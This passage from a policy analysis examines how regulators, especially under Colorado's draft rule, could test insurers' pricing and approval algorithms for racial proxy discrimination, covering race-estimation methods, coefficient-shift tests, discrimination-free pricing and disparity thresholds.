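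The Lendio results fit this account, but they don't prove that lenders did it on purpose. Ordinary errors would also shrink a gap, as they did with party registration. Estimated race understated the gap more at banks than at financial technology firms. That is suggestive, because banks are generally supervised more closely, but the two kinds of lender also differ in how they judge applicants.

The same could happen in insurance under Colorado's draft, which specifies the estimation method in advance. An insurer could run BIFSG on its own applicants and adjust its model until the measured disparity fell below the limit. Even a well-meaning company might do this, since the draft requires a lower *measured* disparity and the company has no other measure.

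### Ranges instead of single figures

Even with more data, the analyst in the two-neighbourhood example could not determine the race-based lender's true gap. The records show 58 approvals in North and 42 in South, but not how many went to each group. At one extreme, members of A got all 58 approvals in North and 30 of the 42 in South, which gives a gap of 76 points in A's favour. At the other, members of B got 30 of the approvals in North and all 42 in South, which gives a gap of 44 points in B's favour. Every gap in between is also possible.

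Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, work out such ranges in general. If a fraction *p* of the people with a given name and address belong to group A, and the lender approves a fraction *q* of them, then the fraction who are both in A and approved lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

Adding up these limits across all names and addresses gives the lowest and highest possible approval rates for each group. The range shrinks to a single figure if the names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision. This is why the address-based lender's gap must be exactly 40 points, even though nobody knows any applicant's race.

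Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to estimate race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and also included zero. The public data again lacked surnames, which would have helped. In a separate study of dosing for the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data gave much better information about race, enough to show that the dosing algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who needed one.

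A range requires fewer assumptions than a single estimate, but it still relies on accurate race probabilities, and Census figures may be wrong for a particular company's applicants. A regulator could pass an insurer whose whole range is within the tolerance and act against one whose whole range is outside it. Many insurers would probably fall into neither category, and the regulator would then know that it needed better race data before judging them.

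### More accurate estimates of race

Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, tried to reduce errors in estimated race by training neural networks on the spelling of names and neighbourhood data. Among 981,288 voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, the resulting model labelled 17.8 percent of non-white people as white, compared with 28.0 percent for BISG. All three researchers work for aequumAI, the company behind the model, but they acknowledge that higher accuracy alone cannot solve the mixing problem.

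Fewer wrong labels would reduce the mixing, but the remaining errors could still correlate with neighbourhood, because the model uses neighbourhood data too. A regulator could adopt a model like this but would have to make sure every insurer used the same version. Examiners would also find it harder to check than BISG, which they can reproduce from Census tables.

Greengard and Gelman's correction, which adjusts BISG estimates to match known population totals, reduced the average error for North Carolina's counties from 7 to 3 percent in 2020. It should help a regulator that knows the racial make-up of an insurer's applicants or can estimate it from a survey. But Greengard and Gelman point out that if the remaining errors correlate with the outcome, a disparity estimate can be wrong even when the population totals are nearly perfect.

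Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues deal with this more directly by using the outcome to estimate race. With the race-based lender, 49 of the 58 people approved in North (84 percent) belong to A, compared with only half of the 42 people refused. An analyst who knew those percentages and the ones for South could weight applicants by them and recover the true 40-point gap.

Learning them requires a sample of people whose race and outcome are both known. The estimates are unbiased if they are mean-consistent, which roughly means that the predicted probabilities match the real racial shares on average. A regulator could collect such a sample from each insurer's applicants, but a sample from one company might not suit another with a different model or different customers.

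### Using surnames to correct the gap

Other corrections keep the race probabilities but change how the analyst uses them. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) uses the probabilities as the explanatory variables in an ordinary regression. For the race-based lender, the approval rate is 16 points higher in North than in South, and the probability of belonging to A is 0.4 higher. Dividing 16 by 0.4 gives 40 points, the true gap.

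The method assumes that name and address don't affect approval among people of the same race. The address-based lender violates this assumption badly, so the same calculation gives 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250 points, which is impossible. To reduce this risk, Fisher and colleagues suggest estimating race from surname alone, though this makes the results less precise.

In a partly synthetic test based on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, Fisher and colleagues cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates to 2.2 percentage points, from 10.6 with ordinary weighting. Part of the improvement came from race probabilities that took applicants' incomes into account. The researchers are affiliated with the company Stratyfy, and a test on real names and decisions would be more convincing.

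McCartan and colleagues keep the address but compare people with different surnames *within* an area. Suppose 80 percent of the applicants with one surname in a neighbourhood are Black, and the insurer approves 74 percent of them. For another surname in the same neighbourhood, 20 percent are Black and the insurer approves 86 percent. If approval rates depend on race but not otherwise on surname, then

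0.8 × Black rate + 0.2 × white rate = 74%

0.2 × Black rate + 0.8 × white rate = 86%

The solution is 70 percent for Black applicants and 90 percent for white applicants. Everyone in the calculation lives in the same neighbourhood, so differences between neighbourhoods can't produce this gap.

In practice, there are thousands of surnames and often few people with each one. The method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), combines all these comparisons in a statistical model. One version uses data from other areas to inform estimates for areas with little data. On North Carolina party registration, it estimated a Black–white gap of 48.5 points, much closer to the true 54.6 than the estimates from either labels or weighting.

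BIRDiE assumes that surname doesn't help predict the outcome once the analyst knows a person's race, area and other recorded characteristics. This assumption would fail if an underwriter reacted to names. It could also fail without prejudice, because the racial categories are so broad. For example, an Asian person named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than the average Asian American. If an insurer's outside data reflect income, surname could predict approval within the Asian group. McCartan and colleagues suggest checking whether the result changes when the analyst also accounts for the more specific ethnic origin of each surname. Insurers can't fully test the assumption without race data.

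A regulator could use BIRDiE for approvals fairly easily. The software is free, it works with BISG's race probabilities, and fitting the model for a million voters took less than 23 seconds on a laptop. It can also account for other factors, such as age or tobacco use. Premiums are harder to test because they are dollar amounts, and the published version handles outcomes that fall into categories. A regulator could test which risk class an insurer assigns to each customer or divide premiums into bands, but it would have to rewrite Colorado's 5 percent premium limit in terms of those classes or bands.

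## How can a proxy for race be told apart from a real risk factor?

The hypothetical insurer's outside score predicted losses partly independently of race and partly because it was correlated with race. An analyst with race data can separate these effects by regression, but the result depends on how the analyst defines a proxy and on whether the analyst studies the insurer's prices or its customers' claims.

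### What "proxy" can mean

Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but Tschantz (2022) found in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that researchers disagree about how to define it. Some definitions depend on intentions, and others on causes or statistical relationships. A test that uses only data needs a statistical definition.

The broadest definition of a proxy covers any variable that correlates with race. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, comes close to this definition by looking for parts of a model that correlate closely with a protected trait and also influence the model's output. The narrowest definition covers only variables that predict losses *solely* because of race. The Federal Trade Commission tested for such variables in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), but also looked for partial proxies.

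Law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) take a middle position in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They consider a neutral practice that harms a protected group to be proxy discrimination if its usefulness to the company comes "at least in part" from that unequal effect, even if the company does not intend it.

One paper's example is a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group wants Black Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of those cancers, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. Most of the customers charged more would probably be Black. But membership would probably predict claims just as well among people of the same race, in which case it is not a proxy for race.

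The invented insurer shows how far the definitions differ. Suppose it can also find out who has a certain shop's loyalty card. Ten percent of group A and 60 percent of group B have the card, but cardholders cost the insurer no more than other members of their own group.

| What the insurer uses | Extra cost predicted, ignoring race | Extra cost among people of the same race |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty card alone | $88 | $0 |
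| Low outside score alone | $160 | $100 |
| Flagged medical history alone | $514 | $500 |
| Low outside score, with medical history also in the model | $100 | $100 |

Every row contains a proxy if correlation with race is enough, but only the loyalty card qualifies if a proxy must predict solely because of race. Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers the card, the score alone and even medical history alone. Medical history alone gains $14 because people with flagged histories more often belong to group B, whose members tend to have lower scores. But the score stops being a proxy once the insurer also uses medical history, so whether a variable is a proxy under this definition depends on what else is in the model.

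A ban on everything that correlates with race would conflict with risk-based pricing. When the invented insurer charges everyone their exact expected cost, group B makes up 16 percent of the people paying $300 and 89 percent of those paying $900. If the insurer set one price for all clear histories and another for all flagged ones, the gap would narrow to 43 versus 67 percent. But among people with clear histories, high scorers would then pay $46 more than they cost, and low scorers $54 less. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove that for any set of exact prices there is a smallest possible difference in racial make-up between price classes, and that an insurer can only go below it by charging some people more or less than their expected cost.

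A ban limited to pure proxies would be too narrow, because it would allow any variable that predicted risk even slightly within each racial group, although most of that variable's predictive power came from its correlation with race.

The middle definition seems the most sensible, but it needs a size limit, or it would count medical history as a proxy for race over $14. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on "proxy power" over time, as courts and people who build algorithms learn more about it.

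### What a coefficient shift measures

The coefficient-shift test puts the middle definition into practice. In a linear regression, the shift that appears when the analyst adds race follows an exact formula:

coefficient without race − coefficient with race = remaining effect of race × association of the variable with race

The remaining effect of race is its coefficient in the second regression, which controls for all the other factors. The association between race and the suspected variable is that variable's coefficient in a separate regression, which predicts race from it and the other controls. The suspected variable's coefficient shifts when race is added, and statisticians call this shift omitted-variable bias. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes proxy discrimination as a special case of this bias.

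Among people with the same outside score, members of group B cost $100 more than members of group A. Group B makes up 80 percent of low scorers and 20 percent of high scorers, so the association between group and score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Adding group to the model therefore lowers the score's coefficient by $100 × 0.6 = $60, from $160 to $100.

If the analyst adds medical history to both regressions, race has no remaining effect on cost, so the shift is zero however closely the score correlates with race. The shift is also zero if race strongly affects cost but the score is not associated with race. A variable is a proxy in this sense only if it is associated with race and race still affects cost once the regression's other variables are included.

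Using estimated race can make the effect look much smaller than it is. If the analyst mislabels a random fifth of each group, people labelled B cost only $44 more than people labelled A with the same score, and the association falls to 0.36. The measured shift is then $16 instead of $60, almost three quarters smaller. If the errors vary by neighbourhood instead of being random, they could make the shift look larger or smaller.

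### Why "any difference" is a bad rule

Under Colorado's draft, an external variable fails if its coefficient changes at all. The formula shows why the American Academy of Actuaries objected. In any sample, chance alone makes both terms at least slightly different from zero, so their product is too.

A shift can also be large without any proxying if the regression has the wrong shape. Suppose groups A and B are the same size. In group A, half the people missed no payments in the past year and half missed one. In group B, half missed none and half missed two. In both groups, a person costs $300 to insure with no missed payments or one, and $600 with two, and the insurer charges exactly that.

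In this example, race doesn't help predict cost once the insurer knows how many payments a customer has missed, so missed payments can't be a proxy for race. But the draft's linear regression fits a straight line to prices that stay flat and then jump. Without race in the regression, the line rises by $136 per missed payment. With race, it rises by $120, and belonging to group B appears to add $90. The insurer would have to fix a variable that isn't a proxy. If the regression had a separate term for each number of missed payments, adding race would not change the estimated effect of missed payments.

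The draft uses logistic regression for approvals, which creates another problem. Suppose an insurer's underwriters favour group A, and half of each group own their homes.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners approved | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Renters approved | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Odds for homeowners ÷ odds for renters | 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Logistic coefficient on owning a home | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.85 |

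The coefficient on home ownership rises from 0.85 to 1.10 when race is added to the model. Home ownership can't be a proxy for race, since it is equally common in both groups. The coefficient changes because odds ratios don't average the way differences in percentage points do, a property called non-collapsibility. This insurer's underwriters do discriminate, but the draft would have the insurer fix its use of home ownership instead.

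Owning a home adds 20 percentage points to the chance of approval on average, whether or not the analyst accounts for race. The draft could convert the logistic coefficients to percentage points here, as it already does in its first test of approvals.

The direction in which a coefficient changes also matters. If a variable's apparent link to losses comes partly from race, adding race to the model should shrink the variable's coefficient. The home-ownership coefficient grows instead, but the draft counts a change in either direction.

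Huang and Hooker propose a better rule. They flag a variable only if the shift in its coefficient is statistically significant and exceeds 10 percent of the original value, a minimum they describe as their own judgement. They also correct the standard error of the shift, because the usual one is far too large when both regressions use the same computed prices. Their rule would flag the outside score in the pricing example, where the shift is 38 percent. If a fifth of the race labels were wrong, the shift would be just under 10 percent and the score would not be flagged.

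### Proxies that don't show up in prices

Even if the regulator sets a sensible limit, the draft is open to a more basic objection because it tests for shifts in approvals and premiums, which the insurer decides, rather than in claims. If the regression reproduces the insurer's decision rule, adding race to it can't change anything.

Take the insurer that prices on the outside score alone, charging $420 to high scorers and $580 to low scorers. Group B pays $548 on average and group A pays $452, so this insurer would exceed the draft's 5 percent limit and have to test its variables. Here is what the test would find, next to the same test on claims:

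| Outcome in the regression | Coefficient on a low score, without race | With race | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $160 | $160 | $0 |
| Claims | $160 | $100 | $60 |

The score passes the draft's test, although $60 of the surcharge comes from the racial make-up of the low scorers. Everyone with the same score pays the same premium, so race has no remaining effect on price once the regression includes the score. The score became a proxy for race earlier, when the insurer used past claims to set the surcharge for low scores.

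Many real models are too complicated for a simple regression to reproduce. Huang and Hooker point out that a pricing algorithm usually gives the same price for the same profile, so whatever the regression leaves unexplained is approximation error, not chance. Race may pick up some of that error, as it did with the missed payments. Under the draft, a harmless variable could therefore fail in a complicated model, and a real proxy could pass in a simple one.

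A shift in prices can still help when an outside auditor doesn't have all the insurer's rating factors. Race may then reflect the effect of a hidden factor, such as a surcharge for certain neighbourhoods. The auditor would know something was missing, but not whether risk justified it. This would be less of an issue under Colorado's draft, because the insurer would include all its own variables. The test could also detect underwriters who override the model more often for one group.

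Claims are better evidence because no pricing formula determines them. But an insurer has claims only from people it accepted, and a life insurer may wait decades for enough of them. The insurer could start with the older claims it used to build its model, and repeat the test as new ones arrive.

### The test on car insurance claims

The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 study of credit scores is the best-known proxy test on claims. Five car insurers, with 27 percent of the US market in 2000, supplied data on policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The Commission divided customers into ten equal bands by credit score and estimated how the amount paid on claims varied between the bands, controlling for standard factors such as age and driving history.

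Scores predicted claims within every racial and ethnic group, so they were not *solely* a proxy. To look for a partial effect, the agency added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model. These are the estimated claims of people in the lowest band, as a multiple of those in the highest:

| Type of cover | Without race, ethnicity and income | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 |
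| Damage to one's own car in a collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft, vandalism, fire and hail | 1.95 | 1.74 |

For damage to other people's property, the estimate for the lowest band rose slightly. The shift formula explains the contrast. Black and white customers had similar property damage claims once the model included the other risk factors, so there was little racial difference for scores to reflect. For theft and vandalism, insurers paid out 63 percent more for Black customers and 45 percent more for Hispanic customers than for similar white customers.

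Those differences may have less to do with race than they seem to. The agency measured geographic risk from property damage claims, which mostly reflect accidents rather than theft. It warned that race might be acting as a proxy for the risk of car theft in a neighbourhood. With a better measure of theft, the remaining effect of race would be smaller, and the shift would probably be smaller too. A proxy test therefore depends on the quality of its other controls, even when nobody disputes the race data.

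Overall, using scores raised the predicted risk of Black customers by 10 percent, or 8.9 percent with the proxy effect removed. For Hispanic customers, the figures were 4.2 and 3.5 percent. The proxy effect accounted for about a ninth of the increase for Black customers and a sixth for Hispanic customers. This effect can reasonably be called small, though it is not negligible for the customers whose premiums it raises.

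Ordinary rating factors had similar effects. The agency's measure of geographic risk raised predicted risk for Hispanic customers by 3.3 percent, and the extra controls cut that increase by a third, to 2.2 percent. The number of years a customer had stayed with the same insurer was also a partial proxy. A regulator that applied Colorado's "any difference" rule to claims could reject these factors along with credit scores.

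The agency also built its own score from 15 credit variables, then repeated the process while controlling for race, ethnicity and income. Only two of the 15 variables changed. Most of them were evidently not selected because they acted as proxies for race, although Black and Hispanic customers tended to have more of the missed payments and high balances that lower a score.

One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, voted against the report. insideARM, a news site for the debt collection industry, quoted her as distrusting "the integrity of the underlying data set". The insurers had already given the same information to a study that their trade associations paid for, which was some reason for concern about who chose the data.

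Critics added, in the statement published by the Consumer Federation of America, that other factors might explain the link between scores and risk. The agency found too little evidence to choose between the possible explanations. Its test could show that race accounted for little of the link, but not that poor credit makes people worse drivers. The agency also had no data on individual incomes, only the average for each neighbourhood.

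In 2017, Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum examined the common suspicion that credit scores act as a proxy for income. According to Prince and Schwarcz, the study found that one insurer's scores did not. It doesn't establish whether credit scores act as a proxy for race. The data behind the 2007 study are about 25 years old and date from well before insurers began using the range of outside data that Colorado's law covers.

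### Predicting race from the rating variables

Another approach is to predict each person's race from the variables the insurer uses, instead of using them to predict prices or claims. If the prediction is accurate, the variables contain enough information to stand in for race. Huang and Hooker attribute this approach to du Preez and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024.

The test needs no claims data and doesn't depend on the form of the pricing model. It can also consider all the variables together, so it can catch a combination that reveals race when no single variable does. But it shows only that the variables could act as a proxy for race in the pricing model.

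For the invented insurer, guessing that every low scorer belongs to group B and every high scorer to group A is right 80 percent of the time. Adding medical history doesn't make the best guess more accurate, but it removes the proxy effect. An insurer that prices on the score alone overstates the score's effect by $60, while one that also uses medical history doesn't overstate it.

This makes the approach more useful as a first screen than as a pass-or-fail test. If nobody can predict race from an insurer's variables, those variables have almost no association with race, and the shift formula implies that they can't be much of a proxy for it. A regulator could clear those insurers quickly and test the rest using claims data. Regulators would need to be careful when race is estimated, though, because BIFSG uses addresses, and any variable based on location will therefore appear to predict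 race better than it does.

### Removing the effect of race from the price

After an insurer drops a proxy, the usual remedy, the remaining variables may take over its role. When the invented insurer drops the score and keeps medical history, the extra charge for a flagged history rises from $500 to $514. Prince and Schwarcz expect AI to make this worse, because a model without the obvious proxies will use less obvious ones. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two variables together acted as a proxy, and removing one raised measured discrimination from 14.0 to 24.8 percent. *Big Data and Discrimination* reports a simulation with real mortgage data in which restricting the inputs could have little effect on disparities or even widen price gaps.

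*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes keeping the disputed variables and removing only their proxy effect. The company fits its model with race included, so that the other coefficients don't absorb race's influence. It then makes predictions using the same average value of race for everyone. According to the paper, this predicts better than banning the disputed variables.

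Lindholm and colleagues' discrimination-free price extends the idea to models of any form:

price(X) = Σ μ(X, d) · P\*(d)

As before, μ(X, d) is each group's average cost, but the weights P\*(d) are now the same for everyone.

The choice of weights can matter. In the original example, equal weights gave premiums of $450 and $550, which covered all claims. Now suppose a low score adds $100 to costs in group A but $200 in group B.

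| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, group A | $400 | $500 |
| Average cost, group B | $500 | $700 |
| Price that ignores race | $420 | $660 |
| Discrimination-free price, equal weights | $450 | $600 |
| Discrimination-free price, 40% A and 60% B | $460 | $620 |

Claims total $5.4 million, but the equal-weight prices bring in only $5.25 million. Weighting group B at 60 percent closes the gap. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by the same researchers, calls the groups' population shares the most natural weights but accepts others, for instance to make prices cover costs. A regulator would have to decide how freely insurers may choose the weights, since that choice affects who pays.

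Group B would still pay $96 more on average at the 40/60 prices, compared with $144 more if the insurer ignored race and $240 more at exact cost. The method removes the part of the score's effect that comes from acting as a proxy for race. It does not equalise average prices, so it will not satisfy anyone who objects to unequal averages in themselves.

*A multi-task network approach* notes that the method's averaging has a causal justification only if claims follow a certain causal structure. Averaging alone doesn't show that a low score leads to higher costs for reasons unconnected with race. If past discrimination in lending lowered people's scores and also left them with older, less safe cars, the method would keep the resulting surcharge. Some people would say the surcharge reflects a real difference in risk, and others would say a discrimination law should prevent it.

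Insurers would need race data to fit the model, but not to quote a price. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party hold deliberately altered race records and fit the model for the insurer, correcting for the alterations. Still, a state that required insurers to use race in this way might face a constitutional challenge. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) examines the legal concerns about algorithms that use race or its correlates.

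Another difficulty is that laws such as Colorado's protect several traits at once. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) handles this by working out an adjustment for each trait and combining the adjustments into a kind of average.

Competition may be the biggest practical obstacle. Suppose one insurer adopts the 40/60 prices while a rival continues to ignore race. High scorers would pay $460 at the first insurer and $420 at the rival, so they would tend to leave. Low scorers would pay $620 at the first insurer and $660 at the rival, so they would tend to join. Since low scorers cost $660 on average to insure, the first insurer would lose an average of $40 on each and have few high scorers left to make up the difference. A regulator could prevent this by applying the method to every insurer. But Huang and Hooker cite research showing that fairness adjustments to estimated costs don't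 necessarily lead to fair prices, because insurers also base prices on what customers are willing to pay.

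## How large a disparity is acceptable, and who must prove it?

Colorado's draft allows gaps in approval rates of less than 5 percentage points. That limit can be strict or lenient depending on which rates the test compares, which group is the benchmark, which factors the analyst controls for, and what happens when there is too little data for a clear answer. A regulator has to settle these questions as well as the number.

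### Four rules applied to the same refusals

Suppose an insurer refuses 2 percent of applicants from group A and 6 percent from group B, so it approves 98 and 94 percent.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 percentage points | 98 − 94 = 4 points | Passes |
| Limit of 5 percent | 4 ÷ 98 = 4.1% fewer approvals | Passes |
| Four-fifths rule | 94 ÷ 98 = 0.96, above the minimum of 0.80 | Passes |
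| Statistical significance alone | Depends on the number of applicants | Passes with 100 in each group, fails with 1,000 |

The insurer still refuses members of group B three times as often, at a rate of 6 percent compared with 2 percent. If the 5 percent limit applied to refusals instead of approvals, the insurer would far exceed it, because group B's refusal rate is 200 percent higher. When nearly everyone is approved, the ratio of approval rates stays close to 1 even if refusal rates differ greatly.

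The four-fifths rule comes from employment guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The rule makes more sense in hiring than in life insurance, because employers turn most applicants away. An employer that hires 10 percent of one group and 6 percent of another fails the test with a ratio of 0.60, although the gap is only 4 points. A life insurer that approves 98 percent of group A could refuse almost 22 percent of group B, about eleven times group A's refusal rate, and still pass.

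A ratio of 0.80, applied to premiums, would let an insurer charge one group 25 percent more than another. On a $500 annual premium, the difference is $125, compared with $25 under a 5 percent limit. Colorado's draft contains no such ratio, although Huang and Hooker at one point call 0.80 the state's tolerance.

The rule is also losing support in employment law. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office dropped the 1978 guidelines from its rules on 31 July, after a Justice Department opinion found them inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent its own proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. The National Law Review says the agency's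 agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. An insurance regulator could still use the ratio, but would have to defend it on its merits.

A test of statistical significance sets no limit on how large a disparity can be. The 4-point gap becomes significant at about 185 applicants in each group, so the result depends as much on the company's size as on its conduct. The numerical limits at least reflect a rough judgement about how much disparity matters. Huang and Hooker's list of future work includes a way to derive tolerances from what excess premiums cost consumers.

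### What the test should hold constant

Suppose the same insurer has two application routes. It approves 99 percent of applicants on the fast route, which requires no medical exam, and 89 percent on the slow route, which requires one. It sends 90 percent of group A to the fast route, but only half of group B. This difference in routing accounts for the whole 4-point gap in approval rates, so the gap disappears if the analyst controls for the route.

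Whether this control is fair depends on how the insurer assigns the routes. The regression gives the same result whether the insurer sends people to the slow route because they have a serious illness or because of a score built from shopping records. The control removes a difference that most people would accept in the first case, but in the second it hides the kind of decision that Colorado's law is about.

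Leaving a factor out can also hide a disparity. Suppose an insurer approves 99 percent of young applicants and 91 percent of older applicants in group A, but 95 percent and 87 percent in group B. If a quarter of group A's applicants are young and three quarters of group B's are, the overall approval rate is 93 percent for both groups. A test must control for age to show that group B's approval rate is 4 percentage points lower among both young and older applicants.

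Actuaries have mostly pushed for more permitted factors. The American Academy of Actuaries suggested health history as a control. It also objected to the draft's requirement that some traditional factors have a "direct" relationship to mortality, because the word might imply that those factors cause death. It wanted a rational explanation to be enough. That is reasonable for a factor like licence suspensions, which the draft's definition of driving records leaves out. But this standard would exclude few variables, because someone can usually think of a rational explanation after seeing that a variable predicts deaths.

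Huang and Hooker point out that insurers can calculate most of the measures suggested in New York's guidance either from raw outcomes or after controlling for risk factors, and that the guidance doesn't specify which. They propose that the auditor fix the list of legitimate factors before looking at the data, preferably using factors the regulator already recognises. This would stop a company from trying every combination of factors and reporting the most favourable result, but it would not settle which factors belong on the list.

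No set of controls can account for people who never applied. Birnbaum (2021), who directs the consumer group Center for Economic Justice, argues in *Addressing Systemic Racism in Insurance* that insurers now control access to coverage mainly through marketing, because they use outside data to aim offers at the most profitable customers. An insurer could steer its advertising away from one group and still approve applicants from every group at the same rate.

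### Should there be a limit at all?

Many insurers reject the idea of a limit on disparities. Klarkowski (2025), in *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Risk-Based Pricing*, makes their case on behalf of NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers. In her view, an outcome is bad when price diverges from risk, whatever group the customer belongs to. She argues that if a regulator removed a predictive factor because it affected groups unequally, people with different risks would pay the same, which is itself unfair discrimination in the actuarial sense. She adds that the resulting subsidies would not reliably flow from rich to poor, since a low-risk middle-class driver might subsidise a high-risk billionaire.

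This is a good argument against requiring equal average prices, but a much weaker one against a test for proxies. When the hypothetical insurer priced on the outside score alone, low scorers in group A paid $580 but cost the insurer only $500 on average. Their price had diverged from their risk, which is how Klarkowski defines a bad outcome.

Klarkowski also says advocates believe everyone should pay the same price, but Birnbaum asks for less. He would run a coefficient-shift test on claims, drop any variable that stops predicting claims once race is included, and correct the coefficients of the rest. He argues that this makes pricing more accurate. He would try to reduce the remaining disparity only after these steps, and he accepts that some of it can't be removed without compromising risk-based pricing.

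Klarkowski objects that adding *any* variable to a regression reduces the predictive power of the others, so a drop may have nothing to do with race. This objection, like the actuaries' complaint, works against Colorado's "any difference" rule but not against a rule that ignores small shifts.

### A fixed limit and Colorado's statute

Colorado's statute bans a disproportionately negative outcome only if it "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which probably means more than expected losses justify. A fixed limit on price differences between groups would apply regardless of expected losses. Suppose one insurer charges group B 10 percent more than group A, and group B's expected claims are also 10 percent higher. A second insurer charges group B 4 percent more, although the two groups' expected claims are equal. Under a 5 percent limit, the first insurer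 would fail and the second would pass, which seems backwards.

The limit makes more sense as a definition of "disproportionately negative". On that reading, the second insurer's gap is too small to pursue. But the first insurer should then get a chance to show that losses explain its gap, which the draft never provides. The Colorado Division of Insurance took the draft's definition of unfair discrimination from the statute, so an insurer could plausibly argue that conduct the statute allows can fail the test.

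*Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance*, by the reinsurer Gen Re, says that interpreting the results requires a benchmark for comparing racial groups and a threshold for how far results may depart from it. Colorado's draft has thresholds but doesn't use expected losses, the benchmark the statute suggests.

A regulator could account for differences in claims by testing loss ratios, meaning claims divided by premiums, which Huang and Hooker list among the outcomes an auditor might choose. Suppose group A pays $1,000 and claims $600 at both insurers, a ratio of 60 percent. At the first insurer, group B pays $1,100 and claims $660, which is also 60 percent. At the second, group B pays $1,040 and claims $600, or about 58 percent. The test finds a gap only at the second insurer, although group B pays more at both. The regulator would still need a tolerance, but only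 for the part of the price difference that claims don't explain.

This could work for car insurance but, like any test on claims, it would be slow for life insurance and couldn't assess refusals.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

An insurer may be able to avoid a disparity even when losses justify it. The Federal Advisory Committee on Insurance's *DRAFT Recommendations of the FACI Availability Subcommittee to FACI* gives an example from the 1990s, when home insurers used the age and value of a house to decide whom to cover. Fair housing groups objected that homes in minority neighbourhoods tended to be older and cheaper. Their challenges largely succeeded, and insurers switched to asking about details such as the condition of the roof and the age of the wiring. These questions took more effort to answer but were more closely related to the risk of fire or leaks. Birnbaum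 co-chaired the committee's work on availability in 2021, so this account is partly an advocate's.

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff must find such an alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the usual test in employment cases, where the plaintiff must prove that the employer could have found a less discriminatory method without undue hardship. It also notes that the straightforward ways of finding one require access to the trained model or much of its training data. Outsiders rarely have either, but the insurer has both, so it makes sense that New York's guidance calls for the insurer to search instead.

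Opponents fear a heavier burden of proof. Detlefsen (2010), in *Risk Based Homeowners Insurance Under Siege*, warned that if insurers had to show that no less discriminatory method was available, they would abandon valid methods whenever the proof was impossible or too expensive. Low-risk customers would then subsidise high-risk ones and start to leave. He has a point, since nobody can examine every possible model. New York largely avoids this problem by asking insurers to search for a less discriminatory method at least once a year and document the search, rather than prove that none exists. However, an insurer can search half-heartedly and still produce documentation that looks adequate.

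It is less clear how much accuracy an insurer should have to give up. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) traces some of the confusion to the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which told courts to follow the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, when it was also unclear. Courts have accepted that an alternative may bring some administrative costs.

Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would require plaintiffs to show an equally effective alternative, so an employer could refuse one over any real loss of accuracy. New York requires only that an alternative "reasonably meet" the insurer's business needs, according to Mayer Brown's summary. A disparate impact case is also on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment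 Authority*, and may change the federal rules again.

An insurer does not always have to choose between accuracy and equality. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B are bad risks, and the insurer wants to refuse only those. A perfect model would refuse 20 and 40, a gap of 20 percentage points. A model that gets 20 of the 200 applicants wrong is 90 percent accurate. With the same number of mistakes, the insurer could refuse 30 people in each group and eliminate the gap. It would refuse all 20 bad risks and 10 good ones in group A, and 30 of the 40 bad risks in group B. Only an insurer whose model is more than 90 percent accurate would have to lose accuracy to close the gap completely.

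*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) makes this argument in general and concludes that most firms would have a poor defence if they claimed the trade-off was inevitable. But it cautions that less discriminatory alternatives are not always available or easy to find. In the example, the insurer would have to turn away ten good risks in group A, and it might not be able to do that without using group membership. Even if it could, an actuary would object to the result.

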